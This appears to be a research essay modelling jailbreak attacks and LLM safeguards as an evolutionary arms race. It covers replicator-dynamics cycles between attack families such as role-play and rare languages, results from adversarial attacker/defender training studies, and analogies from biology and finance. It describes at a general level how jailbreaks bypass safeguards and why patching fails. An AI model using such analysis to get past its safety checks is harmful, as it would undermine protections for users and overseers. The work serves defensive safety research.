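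The argument applies only to models that are capable enough for the task. If only the best models can do a task, strong safeguards on those models are still useful even if every other model is easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI did not test whether the answers it obtained were correct or would have helped a real attacker.

That advantage is temporary. The institute points out that the cost of building a system with a given level of ability has fallen quickly, so more developers can soon offer the same ability, and some will defend it poorly. In its view, safeguards on leading models mainly give governments and companies time to prepare for when the ability is widely available. The weakest-model argument is therefore most convincing for abilities that many models already have.

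It also assumes that attackers compare models, and direct evidence for this is scarce. People who jailbreak out of curiosity may attack the chatbot they already use, and competitors for a prize attack whichever models the organiser chooses. Trying several models takes time and gives more companies a chance to notice. But switching models often requires only a new account, a far lower barrier than those that may have kept traders out of foreign markets. Companies could test the assumption by pooling their records and checking whether attempts on other models rose after one company patched a popular jailbreak.

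### Prediction 4: new attacks cost more to find as the easy ones go

The institute's timings seem to confirm this prediction. A public jailbreak worked on the earlier system, while the later one required a new jailbreak and a day's work. Davies also says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, and he expects attacks to keep getting more complex.

But jailbreaks would become harder to find whether patches had removed the easy ideas one by one, as the prediction assumes, or the developer had added a new safeguard that blocks easy and hard ideas alike.

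Davies's team could break the same model in 10 minutes on most subjects but needed five hours for biology. If patches had used up the easy exploits, those exploits should have failed on every subject. They still worked on most, so the extra time for biology came from protection the company had built around that subject. FAR.AI's techniques came largely from public sources, yet they still worked on two leading models in July 2026. Easy exploits had not run out there either, because the developers had not blocked them.

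There are also probably too many possible jailbreaks to patch one at a time. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations of their techniques. If the 1.8% that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro were typical, well over a million would work on that model, and blocking a thousand of them would hardly make the next one harder to find. A developer would have to block whole techniques, of which there are only 67. That is possible, but it takes the kind of broad safeguard that would count as investment.

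Only Timm and colleagues kept the search method constant while a developer replaced its model. They ran the same tests on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. In biology, the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert combinations fell from 10 to none. In the other four subjects it stayed about the same or rose, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks on the newer model overall, so new attacks had not become harder to find in general. But this was a single update by a company with weak safeguards, and attacks would be more likely to run out where a developer patches often. The same tests found nothing on the current or previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the results don't establish whether jailbreaks became harder to find there.

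Attackers may still have run out of some easy jailbreaks on the best-defended models as developers fixed the known ones. The UK AI Security Institute lists faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks among the reasons for these models' progress, alongside new training methods and monitoring. The published timings do not show how much of the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours came from such repairs and how much from new safeguards.

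Under the prediction, jailbreaks should also become easier to find when a developer adds something new to attack. This is plausible because, as the institute notes, a more capable model can be easier to break if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring system does not. But nobody appears to have measured how hard jailbreaks were to find just before and just after a developer added a new ability. Automated search can also make them easier to find while the safeguards stay the same, so a drop in difficulty would not be enough to confirm the prediction.

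The rising effort needed to find jailbreaks on the best-defended models and subjects is therefore consistent with the fourth prediction, but investment explains most of the rise, and the ecological explanation remains unproven. A developer could test it by giving one team a fixed set of tools, patching only the jailbreaks that team found, and recording how much effort each new one took. The effort would climb from patch to patch if easy attacks were running out, but if investment were responsible, it would stay roughly level until the developer introduced a new safeguard, and then jump.

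## Models in which attackers and defenders adapt to each other

Records of real jailbreaks are too sparse to show whether old ones revive when defences shift to other attacks, but a small model can show under what conditions this could happen and what pattern it would follow. The two-family example below is original and its numbers are invented. Its mathematics is standard in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones are copied.

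### Two attack families and one defence

Replicator dynamics are equations in which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average of its population. They are simple when there are only two strategies. If a share x of people use the first strategy, and it earns g more than the second, then

x′ = x(1 − x)g,

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. The factor x(1 − x) appears because people copy one another. When almost everyone uses the first strategy, few people are left to convert, and when almost nobody does, there are few people to copy.

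Suppose that jailbreakers choose between role-play and rare languages, and that x is the share of attacks that use role-play. The developer has a fixed amount of defence effort, and spends a share y of it on role-play and the rest on rare languages. An attack succeeds with probability 0.8 if it meets no defence and 0.2 if it meets one. A role-play attack meets a defence with probability y, so it succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − y) + 0.2y, or 0.8 − 0.6y. For rare languages, the probability is 0.2 + 0.6y. Role-play's advantage is the difference between the two, which gives

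x′ = x(1 − x)(0.6 − 1.2y).

The developer wants attacks to fail. Effort on role-play stops 80% of role-play attacks and leaves the others failing at their usual 20%, so 0.2 + 0.6x of all attacks fail. With effort on rare languages, 0.8 − 0.6x fail. If the developer moves staff and computing towards whichever work stops more attacks, then

y′ = y(1 − y)(1.2x − 0.6).

When x and y are both one half, the two families of attack succeed equally often and the two kinds of defence stop equally many attacks, so neither attackers nor defenders have a reason to change. This is the only rest point at which both families are in use. From any other mixture, the shares cycle. The table shows a cycle that starts with role-play at 90% of attacks.

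| Time | Attacks using role-play | Defence effort on role-play | Success of role-play | Success of rare languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6.7 | 50% | 90% | 26% | 74% |
| 13.3 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20.0 | 50% | 10% | 74% | 26% |
| 26.6 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When role-play becomes popular, the developer defends against it and attackers move to rare languages. The developer then shifts its defences to rare languages, and role-play starts working again. A researcher who tested role-play only between times 0 and 6.7 would see its success rate fall by almost half and might conclude that it was dying out. Role-play works best at time 20 but has the most users at 26.6, because attackers take time to copy what works. If real data showed an old jailbreak family's success rate recovering, and its use recovering later, that would be evidence of this kind of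 cycle.

The shares return exactly to where they started because the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant as they change. Each value of the product below its maximum of 1/16 corresponds to one closed loop around the rest point. Near the rest point, where u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2 are small, the equations become u′ = −0.3v and v′ = 0.3u, which describe motion around a circle at 0.3 radians per unit of time. One circuit takes 2π/0.3, or about 21 time units, which is about five months if people switch fast enough for one unit to be a week.

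Among players who learn by copying, larger cycles take longer, because copying is slow when one option has almost disappeared. A cycle between 10% and 90% takes about 27 units of time, and one between 1% and 99% takes about 40. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) analyses players who instead accumulate evidence for each option, and finds that they cycle at the same rate however extreme their starting beliefs are.

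Attacks as a whole succeed exactly half the time over a full cycle, the same as at the rest point. More generally, *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, replicator cycles leave neither side worse off on average. So a developer could see one attack family after another collapse while users become no safer in the long run.

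The example has the same structure as Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The defender is the player who wants a match. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* plots the same closed loops for that game. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that a wide class of learning rules produces similar behaviour in zero-sum games, even if the two players use different rules. From almost any starting point, the players keep returning very close to where they started.

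People's strategies can also cycle. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had volunteers play the game repeatedly against randomly chosen opponents. The group's choices kept rotating, whereas completely random choices would have shown no pattern. However, every choice in rock-paper-scissors loses to another, which is not necessarily true of safeguards.

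### Exploration and delay

So far, everyone in the example copies success. Real attackers also try unfashionable jailbreaks out of curiosity, and a careful developer keeps testing defences against attacks that are currently rare. Suppose that people switch at random at a rate m in each direction. Role-play then loses mx of its share and gains m(1 − x), a net change of m(1 − 2x). *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) uses the same term for mutation. The equations become

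x′ = x(1 − x)(0.6 − 1.2y) + m(1 − 2x)

y′ = y(1 − y)(1.2x − 0.6) + m(1 − 2y).

The new terms push both shares towards one half. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) now rises to its maximum, so the path spirals in to the rest point. Near that point, the swings shrink in proportion to e^(−2mt). Each cycle is about a third smaller than the last if m is 0.01, and nearly 90% smaller if m is 0.05. If only one side explores, the cycles still shrink, but at half the rate. A developer could therefore damp the cycles by regularly putting a little effort into defending against old attacks, even if attackers only copied one another.

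Any steady exploration damps these cycles because nothing else pushes the strategies' shares outwards. In other games, a little exploration is not enough to stop the cycles. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) describes a three-strategy game in which the oscillations disappear only above a critical mutation rate.

Exploration helps the shares settle, but patch delay makes this harder. Suppose the delay makes the developer respond to an earlier mix of attacks. It will keep strengthening its role-play defences after attackers have started to abandon role-play, and will be slow to resume when they return. With a delay of one time unit and no exploration, small swings grow about 2.5 times larger each cycle. With exploration at 0.01, the shares can still settle if the delay is below about 0.45 units, and at 0.05 they can settle with a delay of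 up to about 2.4 units. If one unit is a week, those limits are about three days and 17 days. For comparison, the patch for Fable 5 took up to three weeks.

Attackers also respond late, since news of a jailbreak takes time to spread. Near the rest point, whether swings grow depends only on the sum of the two delays. If that sum is above the limit, the swings grow at first, but exploration keeps both shares away from zero, so the swings stop growing and continue indefinitely.

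*Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017) shows that a longer average delay can turn a stable mixture of two strategies into a lasting cycle, and *Evolutionary dynamics of the delayed replicator-mutator equation* (2021) finds lasting cycles in some games that combine delay with mutation. The effect depends on what the delay applies to, as *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* shows by comparing two models of the same game. In the first, players imitate whatever did well some time ago, and a long delay makes the population oscillate. In the second, new players descend from parents who played some time ago, and the mixture stays stable however long the delay. Jailbreakers who copy from old forum posts are closer to the first model.

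### What keeps a cycle going

The example assumes that defending against one family leaves the other exposed. The cycle disappears if the developer can instead keep every protection it has built without giving anything up. Attackers use role-play until the developer blocks it, then move to rare languages until the developer blocks those too. Both families end up succeeding 20% of the time, and attackers have no reason to return to role-play because that defence is still in place. New families could still work at first, but each would decline once and not recover.

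Cycles therefore require that keeping old protections has a drawback, such as using up a fixed limit on false positives. Suppose that a filter strict enough to stop role-play jailbreaks blocks one harmless request in 1,000, and that a filter strict enough to stop jailbreaks in rare languages blocks a different one in 1,000. If the company accepts only one wrongly blocked request in 1,000 across both filters, it has to loosen one to tighten the other.

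Forgetting during retraining, which OpenAI checked for in GPT-6 Astra, could unintentionally have the same effect. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an accepted change to an AI system as evolution only if it affects later versions. By that test, a patch that the next model loses is a temporary repair rather than evolution.

Limited staff can also force a choice, particularly when people have to investigate suspicious accounts or write new training examples. An automatic filter may need little attention once it works, so staffing probably matters more for monitoring than for classifiers.

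A looser limit on protection makes the cycles smaller. Let B be the total protection a developer can provide, where 1 would fully cover one family of attacks and 2 would cover both. If the developer divides it equally, attacks succeed with probability 0.8 − 0.3B. With B at 1 that is 50%, as in the original example. With B at 1.5 it is 35%. Even if the developer then fully covers one family, the other keeps half of its protection, so neither can succeed more than half the time. With B at 2, both families succeed 20% of the time, and the developer no longer has to choose between them. A developer can raise B by hiring staff, accepting more false positives or building a better classifier.

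### Predators, parasites and forecasters

The closed loops in the two-family example closely resemble those of the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. Role-play attacks correspond to the prey, and the defences against them to predators, which multiply where prey is common. *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games* (2014) cites a theorem that the paths of a zero-sum replicator system with two populations can be mapped onto those of a predator–prey system, although the two systems may move along them at different speeds. Both sets of equations can explain why a cycle exists, but neither gives it a natural size, so a single shock, such as a new model release, would move the system permanently onto a different loop.

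In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that within many groups of fossil organisms, the chance of extinction was about the same however long a species or genus had already survived. He suggested that competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving, so each species must keep adapting just to maintain its position. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

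If jailbreaks followed a similar pattern, one that had worked for a year would be as likely to fail in the next month as one that had worked for a week. A researcher could test this by collecting data on when many jailbreaks first worked and first failed. But a constant risk of failure would not prove the hypothesis, because model updates at random times would also produce it.

Red Queen coevolution can take two forms. In an arms race, both sides steadily improve and old attacks remain ineffective. In fluctuating selection, each side specialises against whatever is common at the time, so old attacks can become effective again. Biologists tell the two apart by testing hosts against parasites from their own past, present and future. Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues did this in 2007 by reviving water fleas and a bacterial parasite from successive layers of pond mud. Parasites were generally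 best at infecting water fleas from their own time, which points to fluctuating selection.

In 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey found a pattern closer to an arms race when they grew bacteria and viruses together in the laboratory: later bacteria resisted earlier viruses well. In 2011, Alex Hall and colleagues reported that the arms race in the same pair of species slowed over a longer period and gave way to fluctuating selection. A likely reason is that resisting many viruses at once increasingly harms the bacteria in other ways, which is the same sort of trade-off that keeps the two-family example going. Early progress against jailbreaks could therefore be real even if later progress takes a different form.

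In this example, attackers from time 0, 90% of whom used role-play, succeed 50% of the time against the defence from the same time, 31% against the defence from time 6.7, and 69% against the defence from time 20. A researcher who tested them only against the defence from time 6.7 would conclude that the developer had made progress. To detect a cycle, the researcher would need attackers and defences from many dates, covering at least one full period.

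Cycles can also arise when being careful costs money, as in a 1997 economic model by William Brock and Cars Hommes. Producers in the model predict next season's price either by using last season's price for free or by paying for an accurate forecast. When prices are stable, the free rule works almost as well, so producers stop paying for forecasts. Their cruder predictions then make prices unstable, and accurate forecasts become worth buying again.

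How many producers use each rule depends on its recent profit U and on a number β, the intensity of choice, which measures how strongly they respond to differences in profit. Rule h attracts a share of producers equal to

exp(βU_h) / Σ exp(βU_j),

where the sum covers all the rules. Suppose that the market is calm, both rules predict equally well, and the accurate forecast costs 1. If β is 1, about 27% of producers still pay for it. If β is 5, fewer than 1% do, and hardly anyone is left to steady the market when it is next disturbed. Brock and Hommes showed that a high intensity of choice can lead to complicated and even chaotic price movements.

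A developer could go through the same cycle with only one attack family. Strict safeguards make attacks rare, false positives then look like the larger problem, the developer relaxes the safeguards, and the attacks return. This also requires the developer to judge safeguards by recent results. A company that kept its safeguards during quiet periods would avoid the cycle, but it would have to accept user complaints about safeguards against attacks that nobody was seeing.

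More recent market models combine copying, exploration and outside shocks. *FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with 20 types of trader, ranging from simple trend followers to language models that read the news. Its exploration term pulls the traders' shares towards a randomly varying target. For two strategies and a target of one half, the term has the same form as m(1 − 2x). After an artificial burst of good news, the population spread across more strategies, while bad news concentrated it in traders based on language models. Exploration maintained a background level of variety, and copying mostly determined the long-run outcome. Such a market may never complete a regular cycle, because the shocks keep changing which strategies do well.

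### Training attackers and defenders together

Researchers have built contests in which AI models take turns improving against each other. One model learns to rewrite harmful requests to get past a defender, and the defender learns to stop them. These experiments are designed to produce better safeguards, but they can also show whether defenders forget old attacks. Three studies from 2026 tested this or gave related evidence.

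In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, a type of input classifier. Their attacking system keeps a written list of strategies and adds new ones that work, and the list grew from 50 to 200 during the experiment. Training took 20 rounds of 500 examples, and each round began with the guard from the previous one. Harmless requests made up 90% of the examples, and half of these used the same kinds of disguise as the harmful ones, to stop the guard from simply learning that unusual wording is dangerous.

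In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) instead trained the defender, the model that answers the user. They froze the attacker while the defender learned, then froze the defender while the attacker learned. They penalised the defender for refusing harmless requests as well as for answering harmful ones.

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained four attackers and four defenders at once, with each side facing a frozen committee of its opponents. Every 50 rounds, they replaced the weakest member of each group with a variation on stronger ones. Their scoring also favoured members that differed from the rest, because a single attacker and defender tended to settle on a few tactics and stop learning. Most of the paper concerns flaws in computer code, but they also applied the method to jailbreaks.

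#### Attacks from earlier in training

*Peer Pressure* includes a version of the biologists' test. For each combination in the paper, the table gives the share of attacks that got past the guard and drew a harmful answer from the model behind it.

| | Attacker a quarter of the way through | Attacker halfway through | Final attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard a quarter of the way through | – | – | 38.2% |
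| Guard halfway through | – | – | 31.5% |
| Final guard | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.3% |

The final guard stopped earlier attackers more easily than it stopped the final attacker, so it does not seem to have forgotten them. The final attacker did much better against earlier guards, so the attackers had improved too. Yet throughout training, attackers' success rate against guards from the same point in training stayed at around 11%, with no significant trend. Both sides improved but neither gained an advantage, as the Red Queen hypothesis would predict, and the results from different dates look like an arms race.

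Qi and colleagues compared attackers and guards at seven stages and found the same general pattern, with later guards resisting earlier attackers better and later attackers beating earlier guards more often. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies beat the guard from the 50-strategy stage 84% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also ran attackers and defenders from different stages against each other. They report that the attacker improved at first, then had more difficulty finding new attacks, and the contest settled. Later evidence suggests that it settled because this attacker could find few new attacks, not because the defender had become secure. A defender can therefore remain vulnerable to other attackers after the contest in an experiment has settled. When Qi and colleagues tried their own attacker on three of the finished *MAGIC* defenders, it succeeded on 97% to 100% of harmful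 requests. It needed between 3 and 13 queries per request on average, out of a maximum of 60.

#### Attacks the defenders had not seen

Training reduced the success of unfamiliar attacks, but many still worked. Qi and colleagues kept some attack families out of training. Prompts from these families got past the guard 54% of the time at the 50-strategy stage and 26% at the 200-strategy stage. When the attacker received no feedback from the current guard, the final figure was 38%, so some of the improvement came from the two sides adapting to each other. The test prompts were fixed, and an attacker who could revise them would probably have succeeded more than 26% of the time.

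Wen and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks similar to those in training from 36.5% to 2.3% against one model. Five outside attack methods still succeeded between 11% and 55% of the time, compared with between 44% and 75% before training. The success rate of attacks spread over several turns of conversation fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. The 2.3% therefore mostly reflects learned resistance to the kind of attack used in training.

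Training against a better attacker makes a defender harder to beat. Pahwa and colleagues trained one guard against a fixed attacker and another against attackers that adapted. Their final attacker beat the first guard 18.6% of the time, twice as often as it beat the second. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that a defender became more robust when it trained against a larger attacking model. The study compared its method with the one in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which also trains separate models for attack and defence, and neither was better on every test.

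#### Why no cycle appeared

None of the three studies reports old attacks becoming effective again. This does not rule out cycles among real users, because the experiments made old protections fairly easy to keep. In *DARWIN*, each new guard started from the previous one and kept training on ordinary requests. In *Peer Pressure*, the attackers drew on only six broad families of tactics and used most of them throughout, so the guards never went long without seeing any one of them. The two-family example predicts that cycles will die out under these conditions. Commercial developers face many more kinds of attack and often have to rebuild their safeguards for a new model.

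The trade-off with false positives remained. The *DARWIN* guard passed 80% of a difficult set of harmless requests. When Qi and colleagues left harmless examples out of training, the guard caught more harmful prompts but passed only 25% of the harmless ones. Wen and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off. A defender trained against a frozen attacker let through 12.7% of one set of attacks and helped with 81.2% of a set of safe requests. A defender trained against an adapting attacker let through 19.8% of the attacks and helped with 94.5% of the safe requests.

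These percentages understate the problem for a large service, where attacks are rare. Pahwa and colleagues give the example of their code reviewer, which catches 84% of flawed changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If one change in 100 is flawed, only 7.8% of its alerts are correct. A developer facing so many false alerts would be under pressure to relax any filter that was currently stopping few attacks, but none of these experiments allowed the developer to do so.

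The studies might also have missed a cycle. Pahwa and colleagues say that one of their measures, based on which attackers beat which defenders, could not distinguish steady improvement from a cycle, because random error alone would have produced the same result. In a smaller experiment on code, an attacker's success rose and fell over six short periods, as it might in a cycle. Each period contained only two to four attacks that counted, so a fixed attacker with a constant 45% chance of success could have produced every value by luck. Anyone looking for cycles in jailbreak data would need to check whether chance alone could explain the pattern.

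Raj and Deb did not test any language models, so their wargame proposal adds no evidence on this point. They suggest measuring the pressure on each side by comparing what an attacker or defender achieves against an adapting opponent with what it could achieve against no opposition. This would take many calls to a language model, because every attacker has to meet every defender. Two populations of 50 would need 2,500 matches in each generation, each with at least one call. Raj and Deb also leave open whether taking turns would still keep the contest stable when many groups of attackers and defenders update on different schedules, as they do in public use.

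## When could attack and defence settle?

Economists call a settled state an equilibrium. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2008) describes a market equilibrium as a state in which everyone can carry out their plans, because people who want to buy at the going price find others who want to sell. Attackers and developers cannot both carry out their plans, since the developer plans for the attacker to fail. But "equilibrium" could still describe four situations in jailbreaking.

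Attackers could run out of jailbreaks to find (exhaustion), or stop looking because jailbreaks aren't worth the effort of finding (deterrence). The two sides could also reach a mutual best response, where neither could do better by changing its methods while the other kept to its own. Or there could be a steady turnover, with developers patching jailbreaks about as fast as attackers find new ones. Exhaustion and full deterrence would leave few working jailbreaks, but a mutual best response or a steady turnover could leave many.

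### Do repairs use up the flaws?

Attackers can run out of flaws only if the supply is limited and repairs remove flaws faster than new ones appear. Computer security researchers argued about this twenty years ago. Software companies were spending heavily on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, assuming that each repair left fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* tested that assumption on a public database of vulnerabilities.

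If people find flaws at random from a fixed stock of N, the rate of discovery should be proportional to the number left. After time t it would be

N × b × e^(−bt),

where b measures how fast people find them. Rescorla looked for this decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no reliable sign of it. Grouping the flaws by the year they entered the software produced a clear decline only for those from 1999. The fastest decline Rescorla could get from the data had a half-life of about 2.5 years, and that figure was biased towards showing progress, because recent programs had not existed long enough for anyone to find old flaws in them. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all.

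Rescorla concluded that publishing flaws might do more harm than good. Publication tells every attacker about a flaw, and many users are slow to install the patch. If p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise rediscover the flaw, publishing it reduces the expected damage only when

p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage,

where private damage is what attackers do while the flaw is secret and public damage is what they do after it becomes known. If private damage is a quarter of public damage, p has to exceed 80%. With a huge stock of flaws, p would be close to zero.

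Rescorla also noted that this calculation changes if a company can fix flaws without revealing them. The developer of a hosted model can do that, because its patches reach every user at once. Patching can therefore be worthwhile even if the supply of jailbreaks never runs out.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, answered Rescorla with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over 7.5 years, to the release that introduced each one. Of these, 87 had been present from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that about 68% of all the original flaws had been found. Discovery was slow, with half of the reported original flaws taking more than 2.6 years to surface. In an earlier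 paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment had estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set.

Ozment and Schechter criticised Rescorla's database for often leaving out old versions of a program, which made flaws look newer than they were. But Rescorla had expected this error to exaggerate depletion, so it does not easily explain why he found so little. The OpenBSD developers' attention to security may explain more of the difference.

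Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people fixing vulnerabilities changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A fall in fixes could therefore mean that fewer people were working on them, rather than that fewer flaws were left.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on Firefox. Known vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell in both programs, although people may yet find more in the latest releases. In newly written code, the rate went up and down without reliably improving. The evidence suggests that old code slowly runs out of flaws, while new code keeps adding them.

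### Are jailbreaks like software flaws?

A software flaw is in particular lines of code, and a correct repair removes it. A jailbreak exploits how a model responds to a kind of request, and a patch may block only some wordings of that request, as OpenAI's apparently did in 2023. Developers could never block every jailbreak by patching one prompt at a time.

Attack and defence might settle if a whole family of attacks is exhausted. Rescorla considered a similar possibility for software, in which the discovery of a new class of flaw sets off a rush of reports until the easy examples are gone. Fixed role-play templates, which hardly ever worked on recent Claude models, may be near that point. But attackers can still invent another family, just as programmers can write new code with new flaws.

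Developers also replace models much faster than OpenBSD's programmers replaced their code. At least 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged after 7.5 years, so a repair made in the first year was usually still useful in the last. If a model's undiscovered flaws had a half-life of 2.5 years, people would find only about 4% of them in the eight weeks between OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. People may find jailbreaks much faster than that, but they would need to be many times faster to find most of them before the next model arrived. The next model may have different weaknesses, or keep some old ones, as DeepSeek's did.

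Classifiers are more like OpenBSD's old code, because a developer can replace the main model and keep the classifier's written rules and training examples, which preserves earlier repairs. Exhaustion of flaws is therefore most plausible where a classifier protects one narrow subject and the developer maintains it through several generations of models.

Even then, the attacker has an advantage. Rescorla cites the security researcher Ross Anderson's argument that a large number of obscure flaws favours attackers, because they need only one, while defenders have to find them all. Suppose a system has 1,000 equally well hidden flaws and the developer fixes 900. An attacker searching at the same speed will need ten times as long, on average, to find one. Partial exhaustion thus makes jailbreaks take longer to find, which may put off some attackers.

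### When neither side can gain by changing

In a Nash equilibrium, no player would want to change strategy if they expected the others to keep theirs. In the earlier example with two attack families, role-play and rare languages, the only equilibrium is for attackers and defenders each to split their efforts evenly between the two. Attacks then succeed half the time, so a Nash equilibrium can be a poor outcome for everyone else.

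It is also unclear how the two sides would reach equilibrium. Farmer and Geanakoplos describe two ways a market might do so. In the first, people who know everything about one another and reason perfectly work out the equilibrium. Attackers and developers cannot do this, because attackers do not know how a developer divides its effort and developers do not know about secret jailbreaks. In the second, prices adjust step by step, rising when buyers want more than sellers offer and falling when they want less. Economists eventually learned that this process can cycle without ever coming close to equilibrium.

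Biologists use a stricter standard, the evolutionarily stable strategy, which John Maynard Smith and George Price defined in 1973. Such a strategy resists invasion, meaning that when almost everyone uses it, a few individuals who try something else do worse. If the newcomers do equally well against the common strategy, the common strategy must do better against newcomers than they do against each other.

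The even split in the two-family example fails this standard. When the developer divides its effort equally, both families of attack succeed 50% of the time, so attackers who drift to 60% role-play lose nothing. They have no reason to return to an even split until the developer responds, and that response starts a cycle. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1980 that no mixture can be evolutionarily stable in a contest between two separate groups. A stable strategy requires every alternative to do strictly worse, but people only mix options that do equally well. The payoffs alone therefore will not keep the shares near an even split, though steady exploration by both sides can.

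Good published test results for a defence don't necessarily mean that attack and defence have settled, because attackers may still adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests had found attack success rates near zero for the majority.

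A low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts does not show equilibrium, because attackers might do better by switching to other attacks. Suppose the developer in the two-family example moves all its effort to defending against role-play. The success rate on a test made up of role-play prompts would fall from 50% to 20%, but an attacker who switched to rare languages would succeed 80% of the time. That gain of 60 percentage points measures how far the attackers are from their best response. At the even split, switching gained them nothing, so the developer has improved its test score by moving away from equilibrium.

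Researchers would need two searches to test for a mutual best response. They would hold the safeguards fixed while skilled attackers looked for better attacks, then hold the attacks fixed while the developer looked for a better way to spend the same budget. If neither search found an improvement, the two sides would be in equilibrium among the methods the searchers could think of. A different attacker might still upset that equilibrium, as happened to the defenders in *MAGIC*.

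### Which strategies survive

Evolutionary finance applies the idea of invasion to investors, to find out which strategies still have money after competing for a very long time. *Evolutionary Finance* (Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, 2008) introduces the subject with a betting problem that the engineer John Kelly studied in 1956.

Suppose horse A wins 60% of races and horse B wins 40%, and that winners share the pool in proportion to their bets. Two people start with equal wealth and stake all their money on every race. One puts 60% on A and 40% on B, and the other splits the money evenly. Both get the same odds, so whenever A wins, the first bettor's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When B wins, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If A wins 60 races out of 100, the first bettor ends up about 7.5 times as rich as the second. Someone who staked everything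 on A, the better horse, would lose it all the first time B won.

Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, in *Globally Evolutionarily Stable Portfolio Rules*, proved a similar result for shares. Among investors who always divide their money in fixed proportions, those who divide it according to the companies' expected dividends eventually own everything. No other fixed rule has this property. They had already shown, in *Evolutionary Stable Stock Markets* (2003), that newcomers can invade any market that doesn't value shares according to expected dividends. Evstigneev, Hens and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Equilibrium and Evolutionary Dynamics in Asset Markets*, found that, under very general conditions, some strategy keeps a positive share of the market's wealth in the long run whatever the other investors do.

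Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied people who also decide how much to spend and save. They first assumed complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible future event. Survival then depends only on people's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. They later showed that their original conditions were necessary for survival but did not guarantee it.

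In incomplete markets, a trader with unrealistic hopes about future returns might outlast someone with better judgment by saving more. Evstigneev and colleagues removed this possibility from their model of shares by having everyone spend the same fraction of their wealth. They also kept the number of shares constant and ruled out borrowing and short selling.

The test of invasion also applies to jailbreaking. A set of safeguards would be stable in this sense if no new attack tried by a few people worked well enough for others to copy. A developer could check part of this by trying small numbers of new attacks on its own system and measuring their success.

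The theorems themselves apply less well to jailbreaks. Bets do not change how fast a horse runs, and the dividends in these models depend on outside events, whereas the return on a jailbreak depends on how the developer responds. The theorems also assume that bad strategies lose money until they no longer matter, but a failed jailbreaker may lose only an afternoon and can copy someone else's method the next day.

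The theorems also describe the very long run. If each race stood for a new model and one came out every eight weeks, 100 races would take more than 15 years. Survival is a low standard for a safeguard. An investor survives with even a tiny lasting share of the wealth, and a developer could likewise stay in business while people kept jailbreaking its models. A jailbreak might survive only because the people who have it rarely use it.

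### When attacks no longer pay

Deterrence can meet the biologists' stricter standard. If every attack costs more than it earns, attackers do strictly better by staying away, and the few who try will not attract imitators. But a well-known result in economics suggests that complete deterrence would undermine itself.

Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* models a market with one safe asset and one risky asset. Traders can pay a cost c to learn part of the risky asset's return in advance, but the rest is unpredictable. Informed traders buy more when the news is good, which raises the price, so the others can guess the news from the price without paying. Their guess is imperfect because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price.

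People keep buying the information until those who pay for it do no better than those who don't. If the price already reflected all of it, nobody would pay for it. But then the price would reflect none of it, and anyone who did pay could profit easily. Perfectly accurate prices therefore cannot last. Grossman and Stiglitz call the outcome "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by just enough to cover the cost of the research.

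In their main example, the share of the predictable variation that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where a is the traders' aversion to risk and n compares the size of the predictable variation with that of the unpredictable variation. If a and n are both 1 and the research costs 0.05, the price hides about 11% of the predictable variation. If the cost doubles to 0.1, it hides 22%.

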